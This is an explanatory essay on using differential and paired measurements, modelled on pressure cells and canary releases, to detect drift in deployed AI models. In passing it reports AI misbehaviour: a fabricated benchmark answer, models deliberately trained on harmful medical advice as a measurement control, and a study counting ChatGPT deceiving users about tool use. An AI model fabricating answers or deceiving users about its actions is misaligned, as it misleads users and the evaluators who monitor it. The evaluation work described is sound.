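# Differential measurement for detecting change in a deployed AI model

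## How subtracting a reference reading cancels shared drift

Differential measurement detects change by taking two readings that face the same disturbance and keeping only the difference between them. A familiar industrial example is the differential pressure cell, which compares the pressures on two sides of a diaphragm. The same method may help detect changes in AI models served to the public. Companies can alter these models at any time, and the people who rely on them often have little but test scores to go by. Researchers who evaluate AI models already use parts of the method under other names, such as paired comparison. The case for applying the whole method to AI models rests on an analogy with the pressure cell, which holds only to the extent that the two readings share their disturbances.

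A deployed model, one already in public use, might correctly answer 80% of the questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) at the start of a month and 76% at the end. This fall is drift, a change in a score over time, whether it comes from the model or from anything else in the measurement.

### What could have moved the score

A model's score can change when its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, change. Providers update their models under unchanged names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The serving system, the hardware and software that run the weights and return the answers, can also change a score. In tests for Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, researchers ran the same open models through different hosting companies and found that every model's score depended on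 the host. Some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One never received the correct reasoning setting, so all three reasoning levels performed alike. A serving system can also substitute another model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps passed flagged prompts for Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so an evaluator who did not search the logs scored a mixture of the two.

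Scores also depend on the harness, the software that sends test questions to a model, runs its tools and collects its answers. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changes GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The computer running the test also affects scores. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one Claude model with one harness on one set of tasks and varied only the available memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest, a larger difference than the entire drop in the example.

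Questions also change, sometimes without readers of the scores noticing. In April 2026 the makers of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. Okoth (2026) recounts in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* that the first run used six tasks and the second used thirty. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score fell by about two points, most of that because of a single fabricated answer. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents at a command line, now number their releases to prevent such mix-ups. A change in the first digit means evaluators must run the models again, a change in the second means they need only regrade the stored answers, and a change in the third means the old scores still stand.

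A change in score can also come from the grader, the program, person or AI model that scores the answers. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a case from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents across benchmarks. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 78% to 95% after the project's team corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth that had become impossible.

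When the score comes from live conversations, users affect it directly, because a different mix of people brings different requests. They can also affect a fixed test indirectly. Anthropic's engineers noticed, but did not measure, that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because traffic slows the model's replies.

Chance alone may account for four points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models and two harnesses. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked, though nothing had changed between runs.

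### The subtraction

Call the deployed model's reading A and a second model's reading B. These are the two arms of the measurement, and B is the reference arm, the one meant to stay unchanged. Each reading is a sum:

A = a + c + e_A

B = b + c + e_B

Here a and b are the true levels, the scores the two models would average under fixed conditions. The term c is the common mode, whatever moves both readings by the same amount at the same time, and each e is that arm's own noise. Subtraction gives

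A − B = (a − b) + (e_A − e_B)

and c has gone. Nobody had to know its size or its cause, which is the main attraction of the design for an evaluator who cannot list everything that might have shifted in a month.

A single subtraction yields only the gap between two models. To learn whether one of them changed, the evaluator measures both arms at both dates and subtracts one change from the other:

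(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

Economists call this difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular design used in place of a randomised experiment. Suppose the reference arm is a frozen model, meaning an open model whose files the evaluator keeps and never alters, and its score falls from 70% to 67% over the same month. The frozen model cannot have got worse, so its three-point fall came from the measurement or from chance. Subtracting it from the deployed model's four-point fall, from 80% to 76%, leaves one point for a change in the model. The gap between the two models gives the same answer, since it narrowed from ten points to nine.

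That last step rests on parallel trends, the assumption that both arms would have moved equally if the model had not changed. In the version given by Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, the average change the treated group would have shown without treatment equals the comparison group's average change. No one can observe the first of these changes, since the deployed model either changed that month or did not. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the econometric literature, warns that researchers will often be unsure of the assumption.

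In the equations, the doubt is whether c is really the same in both lines. A disturbance of size d may reach the arms with different strengths, k_A and k_B, and then (k_A − k_B)d stays in the difference and looks like a change in the model. This is unequal exposure. The CORE-Bench team saw an extreme form of it on moving four Claude models from its standard harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, before correcting the grading:

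| Model | Standard harness | Claude Code | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | just over 41% | almost −10 |

Although no model's weights changed, an evaluator monitoring Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 as the reference would have found a false improvement of 18 points. With Opus 4.1 as the reference, the false improvement would have been about 46 points, a larger error than using no reference would have given.

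Milder cases are probably more typical. METR, a research organisation, estimates models' "time horizons", the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR compared its old and new harnesses on five models. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on the old harness, and the other three showed no significant difference. Even a correction to the calculations after testing can affect the arms unequally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a modelling mistake whose correction lowered recent models' results by up to 20% and older models' by less.

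The choice of reference also determines which changes the measurement detects. If the reference is a frozen model on the evaluator's own machines, the provider's serving faults don't affect it, so they show up in the difference. If the reference is another model from the same provider, a fault that affects both models cancels out. An engineer who wants to know whether the weights changed would prefer the second reference, while a customer who has been getting bad answers would prefer the first.

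### What the second arm does to random error

A reference arm removes shared drift but brings noise of its own. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two readings and ρ is their correlation, the degree to which their random errors rise and fall together. The formula holds for two scores and equally for two changes in score. Let A and B now stand for the two arms' changes over the month, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The last column below gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest change that a test of a given size can reliably find. "Reliably" here means four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and it works out at 2.8 times the standard deviation.

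| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 0.9 | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |

One arm alone has a standard deviation of 2 points. When both arms are equally noisy, subtracting the reference reduces random error only if ρ exceeds 0.5. More generally, ρ must exceed σ_B/(2σ_A), so a lower ρ is enough when the reference is less noisy, for instance because the evaluator runs it many times.

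A reference whose correlation is below the threshold may still be useful. In the worked example, the shared drift was 3 points, and repeating the test without a reference arm would not remove that error. With 2 points of noise as well, the typical error is √(3² + 2²), or 3.6 points. Subtracting a reference with no correlation reduces it to 2.8 points. However, the one-point difference left after subtraction in the example is too small to detect in any row of the table.

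Giving two models the same questions is one way to get correlated scores, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. He recommends taking the difference between the two models' scores on each question, then computing the standard error of those differences. This lowers the variance by twice the covariance of their scores, compared with combining the models' separate standard errors. Miller calls the reduction "free" because scores tend to correlate even between unrelated models.

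Miller's numerical example understates the reduction in variance for two models with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5. It gives a reduction of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12, a reduction of one half. As a result, the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference should be about 730, not 969. Both numbers assume that a model's answers don't vary randomly. If each model gives one randomly varying answer per question, marked right or wrong, the same formula gives about 3,600 questions.

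In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compares more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers to any one question. The variance of the paired difference is usually close to the variance of a single model's score. If the two models' scores have equal variances, this implies a correlation near 0.5, so a typical second model is near the break-even point. Combining pairing with repeated answers gives larger gains. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for statistical significance in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers that threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

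Running a fixed test twice, a month apart, cancels question difficulty within each arm because each model gets the same questions both times. Most of the remaining variation comes from randomness in the answers, which the two models do not share. The correlation between the arms' changes could then be close to zero, in which case subtracting the reference arm's change protects against shared drift but increases the random error. Repeated runs can reduce that error.

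Pairing can also help less as the disturbance grows. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) compares image-recognition models' answers on original and altered pictures. Under digital corruptions, pairing cut the variance to about a third of its unpaired value. On the most extreme recaptured pictures, pairing barely reduced the variance, because the models got so few right that their results varied too little to correlate much with their results on the originals.

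*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formulas for standard errors give inadequate error bars on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Even on large tests, the standard error can be too small if the calculation ignores that some questions are related. DROP asks many questions about each reading passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

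Comparing a model with itself measures the noise more directly. Kaplan took two independent samples of an unchanged model and checked that the difference was zero, then created drift of known strength by training copies of the model on bad medical advice. Most of the noise came from the model's own variability, and comparatively little came from the AI judge. Kaplan also argues explicitly that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after the change, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

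### Points or odds

Even when two models share a disturbance perfectly, the measured difference between them can depend on the units. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 86% and another's from 60% to 50%. The first fell by four percentage points and the second by ten, so the first gained six points relative to the second. But the first model's odds of a correct answer fell from 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1, and the second's from 1.5 to 1 to even, so both fell by about a third. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), the falls are 0.38 and 0.41, and the first model's relative gain nearly disappears.

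Subtracting in percentage points can also predict impossible values. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) gives an example in which the comparison group rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the treated group starts at 0.7. Parallel trends then predicts 0.7 + (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.3 for the treated group, but a proportion can't exceed 1. *Compositional difference-in-differences* (2025) avoids this by assuming that the odds change by the same factor in both groups. In the worked example, this assumption predicts 77.7% for an unchanged deployed model, while subtracting in points predicts 77%. The unexplained fall is therefore 1.7 points instead of 1.

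Neither points nor log-odds is the right scale in general, because the answer depends on how the disturbance works. If a task that both models used to solve breaks, both lose the same number of points. If the harness crashes on a random twentieth of all attempts, each model loses a twentieth of its own score, so the two scores fall by different amounts on both scales. (Real crashes are seldom this random. In Anthropic's experiment, most of the attempts that crashed under the tightest limits would have failed anyway.) If a rewording makes every question slightly harder, log-odds is probably the better guess. An evaluator who doesn't know the cause of the drift can't be sure which scale is right, and should at least check whether the conclusion holds on both.

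Two arms that start at the same score avoid most of the difficulty, because equal falls from the same score are equal in any units. Roth and Sant'Anna proved a related theorem that parallel trends holds under every rescaling of the individual outcomes essentially only if treatment was as good as random, if outcomes would not have changed without it, or if the population divides into one group of each kind. The theorem does not apply exactly to benchmark scores, because taking the log-odds of an average differs from rescaling each outcome, but it does suggest why a reference arm at 50% is a poor comparison for a deployed model at 90%.

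### Scores near the ceiling

A score responds less to drift as it approaches its maximum. A fall of 0.4 in log-odds lowers a model's score from 50% to 40%, but only from 90% to about 86%, or from 99% to 98.5%. A reference arm at 99% therefore shows almost none of the shared drift, so subtracting its reading removes almost none of that drift. A deployed model at 99% may also be declining with hardly any change in its score.

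Near the ceiling, the signal shrinks faster than the noise. For answers marked right or wrong, the number of questions needed to detect a given small shift in log-odds is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. Detecting the shift therefore takes about five times as many questions at 95% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same point using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks. A model scoring 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, would get an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, while one scoring 95% would get 176 ± 4. The post assumes constant noise, which overstates the noise at the extremes, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

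The highest achievable score on a test can be below 100%. Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version, and it rescales those scores so that the highest possible one counts as 100%. A raw 55% on such a test is close to the maximum. Multiple-choice tests also have a floor above zero, because guessing earns marks. Log-odds computed from the raw percentage will therefore mislead near both the ceiling and the floor.

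A reading can be insensitive for reasons unrelated to how high it is. One of the models that Kaplan trained on harmful advice reasons step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers barely moved until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Below 90%, even a perfectly matched reference arm would not have revealed this drift in the readings taken with reasoning on, because they contained almost no difference to recover.

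### Which two things to compare

Nothing in the subtraction requires the arms to be two models. What cancels depends on what the arms have in common:

| The two arms | What they share | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, tested together | Questions, harness, grader, date | The gap between the models, and any movement in it over time |
| One model at two dates | Questions, plus harness and grader if nobody altered them | Everything that changed between the dates |
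| One model on two sets of questions | Model, harness, date | The gap in difficulty, including any special familiarity with one set |
| Two groups of users, one on each version | Date, events in the news, load on the service | The effect of the version, plus any difference between the groups |

Comparing one model at two dates takes the fewest resources but protects least against drift. It relies on a stored baseline, a reading taken in the past and kept for comparison, while the other arrangements use a concurrent reference, an arm measured at the same time. Evaluators can sometimes make up for this by running an old model again under new conditions, if it still exists. When METR revised its tasks and harness in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, in part because some were no longer publicly available.

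The roles reverse when two sets of questions are run on the same model. A change in the model affects both readings and largely cancels, so the difference exposes a change in the status of the questions, such as leaked answers that the model has learned. This comparison suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the benchmark has aged rather than whether the model has changed.

Randomly assigning users to versions best supports the parallel trends assumption, because two large random groups should respond alike to anything that affects both, whatever scale is used to measure the response. Random assignment requires control over who gets which version, which the provider has but outside evaluators generally do not. Outside evaluators therefore have to rely on comparisons across models, dates and questions.

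## The differential pressure cell: what it cancels and how it fails

A differential pressure cell, or differential pressure transmitter, measures a small difference between two pressures that may both be large. Industrial plants use these cells to find out how clogged a filter is, how fast a fluid flows through a pipe, or how much liquid a sealed tank holds. Manufacturers publish figures for how well the subtraction works, and engineers know from long experience how it fails. Both are useful for applying the same principle to AI models.

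### How the cell works

Two small tubes called impulse lines carry pressure from the process (the pipe or vessel under study) to the cell. For a water filter, one line starts just upstream of the filter and the other just downstream. They end at ports marked "high" and "low" on opposite sides of a flexible diaphragm. Equal pressures leave the diaphragm in the middle. When the upstream pressure is greater, the diaphragm bends towards the low side. A sensor turns this movement into an output signal, often an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, which equipment in the control room converts to a pressure difference.

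As the filter clogs, the pressure difference across it grows, and so does the signal. In an ideal cell, the overall pressure in the pipe doesn't affect the signal. *Differential Pressure Transmitters*, part of an online textbook on industrial instruments, gives the example of a filter with 10 pounds per square inch (psi) upstream and 9 psi downstream. The cell reads 1 psi, as it would with 10,000 psi upstream and 9,999 psi downstream.

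The textbook shows the nameplate of one cell, the Foxboro 13A. Its full range is 50 inches of water (the pressure under a column of water that tall), or about 1.8 psi. The pressure at both ports can be as high as 1,500 psi, more than 800 times the range. To keep the error at that pressure within 1% of its range, the cell must cancel all but one part in 83,000 of the shared pressure.

Subtracting the readings of two ordinary gauges would be much less accurate. Suppose each gauge covers 1,500 psi with an error of 0.05% of its range, or 0.75 psi. *What Is Static Line Pressure And Why Is It Important?*, by the sensor maker Mensor, explains that the errors of two separate sensors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The combined error here is about 1.1 psi, more than half the Foxboro cell's whole range. In the cell, the pressure common to both sides cancels on the diaphragm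 before the sensor measures anything, so the sensor only has to measure the small difference.

### How much of the shared pressure cancels

Engineers call this cancellation common-mode rejection and express its quality as a ratio:

common-mode rejection ratio = change in the shared pressure ÷ false difference it produces

A perfect cell would have an infinite ratio. In a real one, the shared pressure slightly deforms the sensor, which shifts the reading even when the two pressures are equal. The Foxboro nameplate doesn't give the ratio. Its 1,500 psi is the maximum pressure the cell may carry, and the effect of that pressure on the reading is a separate specification.

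Emerson's *Rosemount 3051 Pressure Transmitter* (2023), the data sheet for a cell with more than ten million installed, does contain the necessary figures. In the version that measures up to 250 inches of water, each 1,000 psi of shared pressure may shift the zero by up to 0.05% of that limit, which is 0.125 inches. Since 1,000 psi equals about 27,700 inches of water, the ratio is at least 27,700 ÷ 0.125, or about 220,000 to 1. (Engineers often state it in decibels, as 107 dB.)

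A ratio that high can still be too low if the leftover error is large compared with the change the user hopes to detect. Users can set the same cell to a span of just 1.67 inches, and an error of 0.125 inches is 7.5% of the span. A more sensitive version, with a limit of 25 inches, has about twice the rejection ratio, but 1,000 psi can shift its zero by 0.25% of its limit, five times the percentage for the 250-inch version.

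Shared pressure can also change the cell's sensitivity. If P is the shared pressure and D is the true difference, then

reading = (1 + sP) × D + zP

The static pressure effect on zero, z, adds the same error to every reading, and the effect on span, s, adds an error proportional to the difference D. For the 250-inch cell, s is at most 0.1% per 1,000 psi. The span error is zero when D is zero, so a cell can pass a test with equal pressures and still give a wrong reading for every nonzero difference.

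Some of the span error is predictable enough to correct. Emerson's *Rosemount 3051 Pressure Transmitter* (2020), the cell's reference manual, gives an example for a higher-range version that measures up to 1,500 inches of water in a process at 1,200 psi. This version reads low by 0.95% per 1,000 psi, which at 1,200 psi is 1.14%, or 17.1 inches at the top of its range. The technician therefore applies 1,500 inches during calibration but enters 1,517.1. The cell now reads slightly high at atmospheric pressure, and at 1,200 psi the two errors almost cancel, giving 1,499.8. (The manual's printed formula multiplies by the lower end of the range, but its worked example correctly uses the upper end.) An uncertainty of 0.2% per 1,000 psi remains, or about 3.6 inches here.

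### Checking the zero

A zero check feeds both sides the same input to see whether the difference reads zero. Software engineers call the equivalent an A/A test. The simplest zero check for a pressure cell is to open both ports to the air. This catches an offset from mounting the cell at an angle, but it can't reveal the effect of shared pressure, because the gauge pressure P in the formula is then zero. A cell that reads zero on the workbench may be wrong at 1,000 psi. *Static Zero*, a short entry on an engineering website, therefore distinguishes an ordinary zero check, done at atmospheric pressure, from a static zero check, done at operating pressure.

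A valve on each impulse line and an equalising valve between the two sides allow a technician to do the static zero check without removing the cell. The technician closes the low-side valve and opens the equalising valve, so that pressure from the high side reaches both ports. Any reading other than zero is then an error. The technician resets the zero, closes the equalising valve and reopens the low-side valve.

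Emerson recommends resetting the zero at line pressure. ABB's *Static Pressure Correction* (2002) advises against it for ABB's flow computers, which already apply a correction that varies with the pressure, so a reset at one pressure can introduce an error at others. Mensor also notes that a reset removes the effect of line pressure only while that pressure stays constant. ABB advises checking the zero at both atmospheric and line pressure, and accepting the correction if the two readings agree within 0.1% of the span.

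A faulty calibration can make a good cell worse. In one of ABB's examples, the cell's true offset at 1,000 psi is 1 inch of water. A leak on the low side during calibration leaves the two pressures unequal, so the cell reads 11 inches. ABB's software treats the pressures as equal, records all 11 inches as the cell's error, and subtracts them from then on. Afterwards the cell reads 10 inches low at 1,000 psi and 5 inches low at 500 psi. ABB also warns that the normal display cuts off values below a set threshold, which makes a negative error look like a perfect zero.

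Even a careful static zero check does not test the whole apparatus. The closed low-side valve isolates the low-side impulse line, so the check cannot detect a fault there. A blocked high-side line could also pass, because the pressure trapped in it would reach both ports through the equalising valve.

### Unequal columns of liquid

A liquid-filled impulse line presses on the diaphragm with the liquid's weight as well as the process pressure. If two lines have the same liquid, height and temperature, the weights cancel. If a gas bubble replaces 10 vertical inches of water in one line, the cell measures a false difference of about 10 inches of water, a fifth of the Foxboro cell's range. Hashemian and Jiang, in Power Magazine's *Pressure-Sensing Line Problems and Solutions*, note that an air pocket on the low-pressure side can make the reading too high. To make the weights cancel, Emerson advises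 installers to keep both lines at the same temperature, fill them to the same level and let out any gas.

The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows how large such an error can grow. A reactor's water-level gauge compared the pressure in a line from the lower part of the vessel with the pressure in a reference leg, a line that should hold a constant column of water. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee, gives an example in which the pressure is 60 kilopascals (kPa) from the vessel and 90 kPa from the reference leg, a difference of −30 kPa. If some of the reference water evaporates and its pressure falls to 80 kPa, the difference becomes −20 kPa, and the gauge shows at least a metre more water although the true level has not changed.

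Something similar happened in Unit 1. At 21:30 on 11 March, a gauge there showed water 0.45 metres above the top of the fuel. TEPCO, the plant's operator, concluded in *Evaluation of plant status by the fuel range water level indicators* that the true level was already below the bottom of the fuel, which is 3 metres below the top, so the reading was at least 3.45 metres too high. By 00:30 the reading had risen to 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel, although nobody had injected any water. The reference leg was most likely boiling dry. *Analyzing reactor water level measurements in the Fukushima Daiichi 1 accident* (2023) supports this explanation with a computer model that reproduces the gauge's behaviour, assuming a small leak let hot steam into the space around the reactor.

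As TEPCO notes, you cannot tell from the difference alone whether the reference side fell or the vessel side rose. A second gauge did not expose the error, because its reference leg was vulnerable to the same heat. At 01:55 that gauge showed water 0.53 metres above the fuel.

Two months later, technicians fed known pressures into the first gauge's transmitter. TEPCO's *Correction of pressure indicator of reactor containment vessel* (2011) lists errors of no more than 0.4%, within the 0.5% tolerance. The transmitter was accurate, but the pressures reaching it had been wrong. Before the technicians refilled the lines with water, the gauge had shown a level 1.67 metres below the top of the fuel. Afterwards the reading went off the scale, and TEPCO put the true level more than 5 metres below the top of the fuel.

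### Blocked lines

Dirt or ice can block an impulse line completely. The plug traps the pressure the line held at that moment, so the output can look normal until the process changes, as Emerson's *Plugged Impulse Line Detection Using Statistical Processing Technology* (2018) explains. If both lines are blocked, the reading stays the same whatever the process does. If only the low side is blocked, the reading is the current upstream pressure minus an old downstream one. If the pressure in the whole pipe then rises by 1 psi, the reading also rises by 1 psi, which is more than half the Foxboro cell's range, even though the filter is no more clogged than before.

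A stuck gauge can make a process look steady. At Fukushima, the Unit 1 gauge read an almost constant 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel from about 12:35 on 12 March. The Investigation Committee calculated that it would read about 1.85 metres below the top of the fuel if the water in both lines had evaporated back to the wall of the containment vessel, where the lines were cool enough to stop the boiling. The reading therefore probably reflected the heights of the two lines, not the water level in the reactor.

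Partial blockages are harder to notice because the steady reading stays correct and only changes in pressure register late. In laboratory tests that Hashemian and Jiang report, a blockage of about 65% of the line's diameter nearly tripled one transmitter's response time but lengthened another's by only about 10%. A delay on one side creates a false difference between the ports while the shared pressure is changing. If the pressure rises by 1 psi per second and one line lags by a tenth of a second, the false difference is 0.1 psi (2.8 inches of water) for as long as the rise continues, which is over 5% of the Foxboro cell's range.

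### Finding a blockage from the noise

Pumps and turbulence make the pressure in a pipe fluctuate constantly. Fluctuations that reach both lines cancel, so blocking one line usually makes the difference noisier. Suppose the shared fluctuations have a standard deviation of 10 units and each line adds independent fluctuations of 1 unit. Leaving aside the noise of the electronics, the standard deviations would be:

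| State of the lines | High side | Low side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 10 | 10 | 1.4 |
| High side blocked | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Low side blocked | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Both blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Emerson's diagnostic software records the normal noise for three minutes, repeats the measurement to confirm that it is stable, and sends an alert if the standard deviation later rises or falls by more than 60%. The system in Yokogawa's *Impulse Line Blocking Diagnosis* also measures the fluctuations on each side and combines them into a "blocking factor" that approaches +1 when the high side is blocked and −1 when the low side is.

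Blocking only one line can reduce the noise if that line contains only liquid and the plug is rigid, because the trapped liquid hardly compresses and so the diaphragm can hardly move. Less noise therefore doesn't always mean that both lines are blocked.

The method also needs enough noise, and a tank of still liquid produces too little. *Developments in impulse line blocking diagnosis* (Hankey, 2010) reports that in steam systems, the pots that collect condensed water absorb most of the fluctuations. Vibrating pipes and changes in flow rate also alter the noise and can hide a blockage or cause a false alarm. Emerson's software can relearn the normal noise level after a large change in the average reading, but if a line is already blocked by then, the blocked state may become the new baseline.

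For these reasons, Emerson ranks the ability to test the diagnostic in place as the most important factor in its success. A technician closes a valve near the process to imitate a plug and checks whether the software responds. This is a positive control, a known change made deliberately to show whether the measurement can detect it.

### What an AI test would have to match

A comparison of AI models can borrow the cell's principle if it meets five conditions:

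| Condition | In the pressure cell | In an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | Both lines start at the same process | Both arms face the same questions, harness and grader over the same period |
| Open paths | Neither line leaks, is blocked or has lost liquid | Fresh answers from the intended model reach the grader in both arms |
| Matched response | Equal changes in pressure move the diaphragm equally and arrive together | A change in the questions, harness or grader moves both scores equally |
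| Working range | The difference fits the span, and the shared pressure is within the limit | Neither score is near its floor or ceiling |
| Checked zero | Equal pressures read zero at the operating pressure | The same model in both arms gives no difference under real test conditions, apart from chance |

Matched response is probably the hardest to achieve. The two sides of a cell's diaphragm are nearly identical, but an evaluator often has to compare two different models. When the CORE-Bench team switched harnesses, the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 rose by an average of 27 points, and the two gains differed by 18. That is a rejection ratio of 1.5 to 1, compared with 220,000 to 1 for the Emerson cell. Evaluators can measure this ratio for their own tests by changing the harness and checking how much of the resulting change in scores remains in the difference between them. The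 result would apply only to that kind of disturbance, so a good ratio for harness changes would not guarantee that the effect of changing the grader also cancels.

For an AI test, checking the zero at operating pressure means using the real questions at the usual volume of traffic, because short prompts on an idle server may not produce the errors that matter. Each copy of the model should run through the connection for its own arm. If both copies share one connection, the check misses faults in the other, just as a static zero check misses a blocked low-side line. Even a perfect zero doesn't prove the test is sensitive, so the evaluator also needs a positive control, such as the models Kaplan trained on known amounts of harmful advice.

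The noise diagnostic may also be worth borrowing. If two models' daily scores normally rise and fall together and the difference between them suddenly becomes noisier, the models may no longer be running under the same conditions. If one model's answers stop varying, the evaluator may be receiving cached answers.

Unlike the cell, most AI tests score each arm separately and then subtract the scores, as in the example of the two gauges, so the errors of both measurements remain. With a stored baseline, the reference also stays at an old value, as it does when an impulse line is blocked.

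## Splitting live traffic between old and new versions: Google's canary analysis and OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Companies that run online services can test a software change without a stored baseline because they control who gets the new version. They send a small share of live traffic to the new version, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two while both are running. Engineers call this canarying, after the canaries that miners once used to detect poisonous gas. Both versions receive requests from the same stream, so a rush of visitors or a public holiday should affect both sets of measurements. Google has used this method on ordinary software for years, and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, now use it on their models.

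### How canary analysis works

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that makes these comparisons at Google. The system evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day to programs, settings and data. A separate rollout tool installs the new version on some servers, which become the canary. The tool then sends the analysis service a list of canary servers, a list of control servers still running the old version, and the period to compare. The analysis service never alters anything in production.

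The service then runs a set of checks. Each check uses a statistical test to compare the two groups on one measurement, such as the crash rate or the proportion of failed requests. The service needs at least five minutes of data, and if any check fails, the whole comparison fails. It returns PASS, FAIL or, if it could not reach a verdict, NONE. The rollout tool then extends the release, reverses it or alerts an engineer. Google deliberately left p-values and confidence scores out of the result because each rollout tool would have needed its own rule for acting on them.

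*Canarying Releases*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running reliable services, gives an example in which a faulty new version (the canary) fails 20% of requests. If the canary receives 5% of traffic, the error rate for the whole service is only 1%. The small share limits the damage, but engineers who look only at the total may overlook the fault among ordinary errors. Comparing the canary's error rate with that of the old version (the control) makes the fault obvious, because the control fails almost no requests.

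A change to one component can also cause problems in another. For example, a new front end, the part of a service that users connect to, might send bad requests to an unchanged back end. To catch this, engineers can run a second comparison, between back-end servers that receive traffic from the canary and those that receive it from the old front end.

### Why the two versions should run at the same time

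Instead of splitting traffic, engineers could replace the old version everywhere and compare the service before and after. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in a service's measurements. After a Monday release, for example, engineers might compare a working day with a weekend. Davidovič and Beyer report "major differences" between the results of before-and-after and simultaneous tests, but they call this evidence anecdotal and give no figures.

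*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four successive OpenAI models misbehaved in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. It covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. At the median, the rates varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. Someone comparing a typical category before and after a release could therefore have mistaken ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. For the largest changes, the rates differed more between models than within them.

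Some of the variation within a model's time in service may have come from OpenAI's own adjustments, including updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation).

Measurements of the old and new versions can be mismatched even when both run at the same time. In one of Google's examples, a canary runs for 30 minutes but the engineers judge it by errors per hour. The hourly figures still include errors from an unrelated fault before the canary started, so the new version fails the evaluation. Google recommends using measurements that cover no more time than the canary has been running.

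### The fresh-baseline rule

A newly started server has an empty cache (a store of recent results), so early requests take longer, and its memory use hasn't settled. A canary is always newly started, so comparing it with long-running production servers mixes the effects of the new version with those of a restart.

Kayenta, an open-source tool from Google and Netflix, deals with this by adding a third group. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that engineers start a new copy of the old version, called the baseline, alongside the canary. The two groups, typically three servers each, receive a small share of the traffic, perhaps 1%, and the production servers stay unchanged. Kayenta works with the release software Spinnaker, whose guide *Best practices for configuring canary* tells engineers to start both groups at the same time, make them the same size, and send them the same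 type and amount of traffic.

Some invented response times show the difference this makes:

| Group | Version | Running for | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Old | Weeks | 100 milliseconds |
| Baseline | Old | One hour | 130 milliseconds |
| Canary | New | One hour | 120 milliseconds |

The new version looks 20 milliseconds slower than production but is 10 milliseconds faster than the baseline. Production and the baseline run the same version, so the 30-millisecond gap between them is a kind of zero check that measures the effect of restarting.

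Kayenta combines its tests into a score from 0 to 100. The suggested Spinnaker setup is a three-hour canary, scored every hour. A score below 75 ends the trial at once, and the last score must reach 95 for the release to go ahead. Three hours is long enough to catch many faults, but a slow memory leak could take days to cause problems, and comparing two newly started groups would not reveal it in time.

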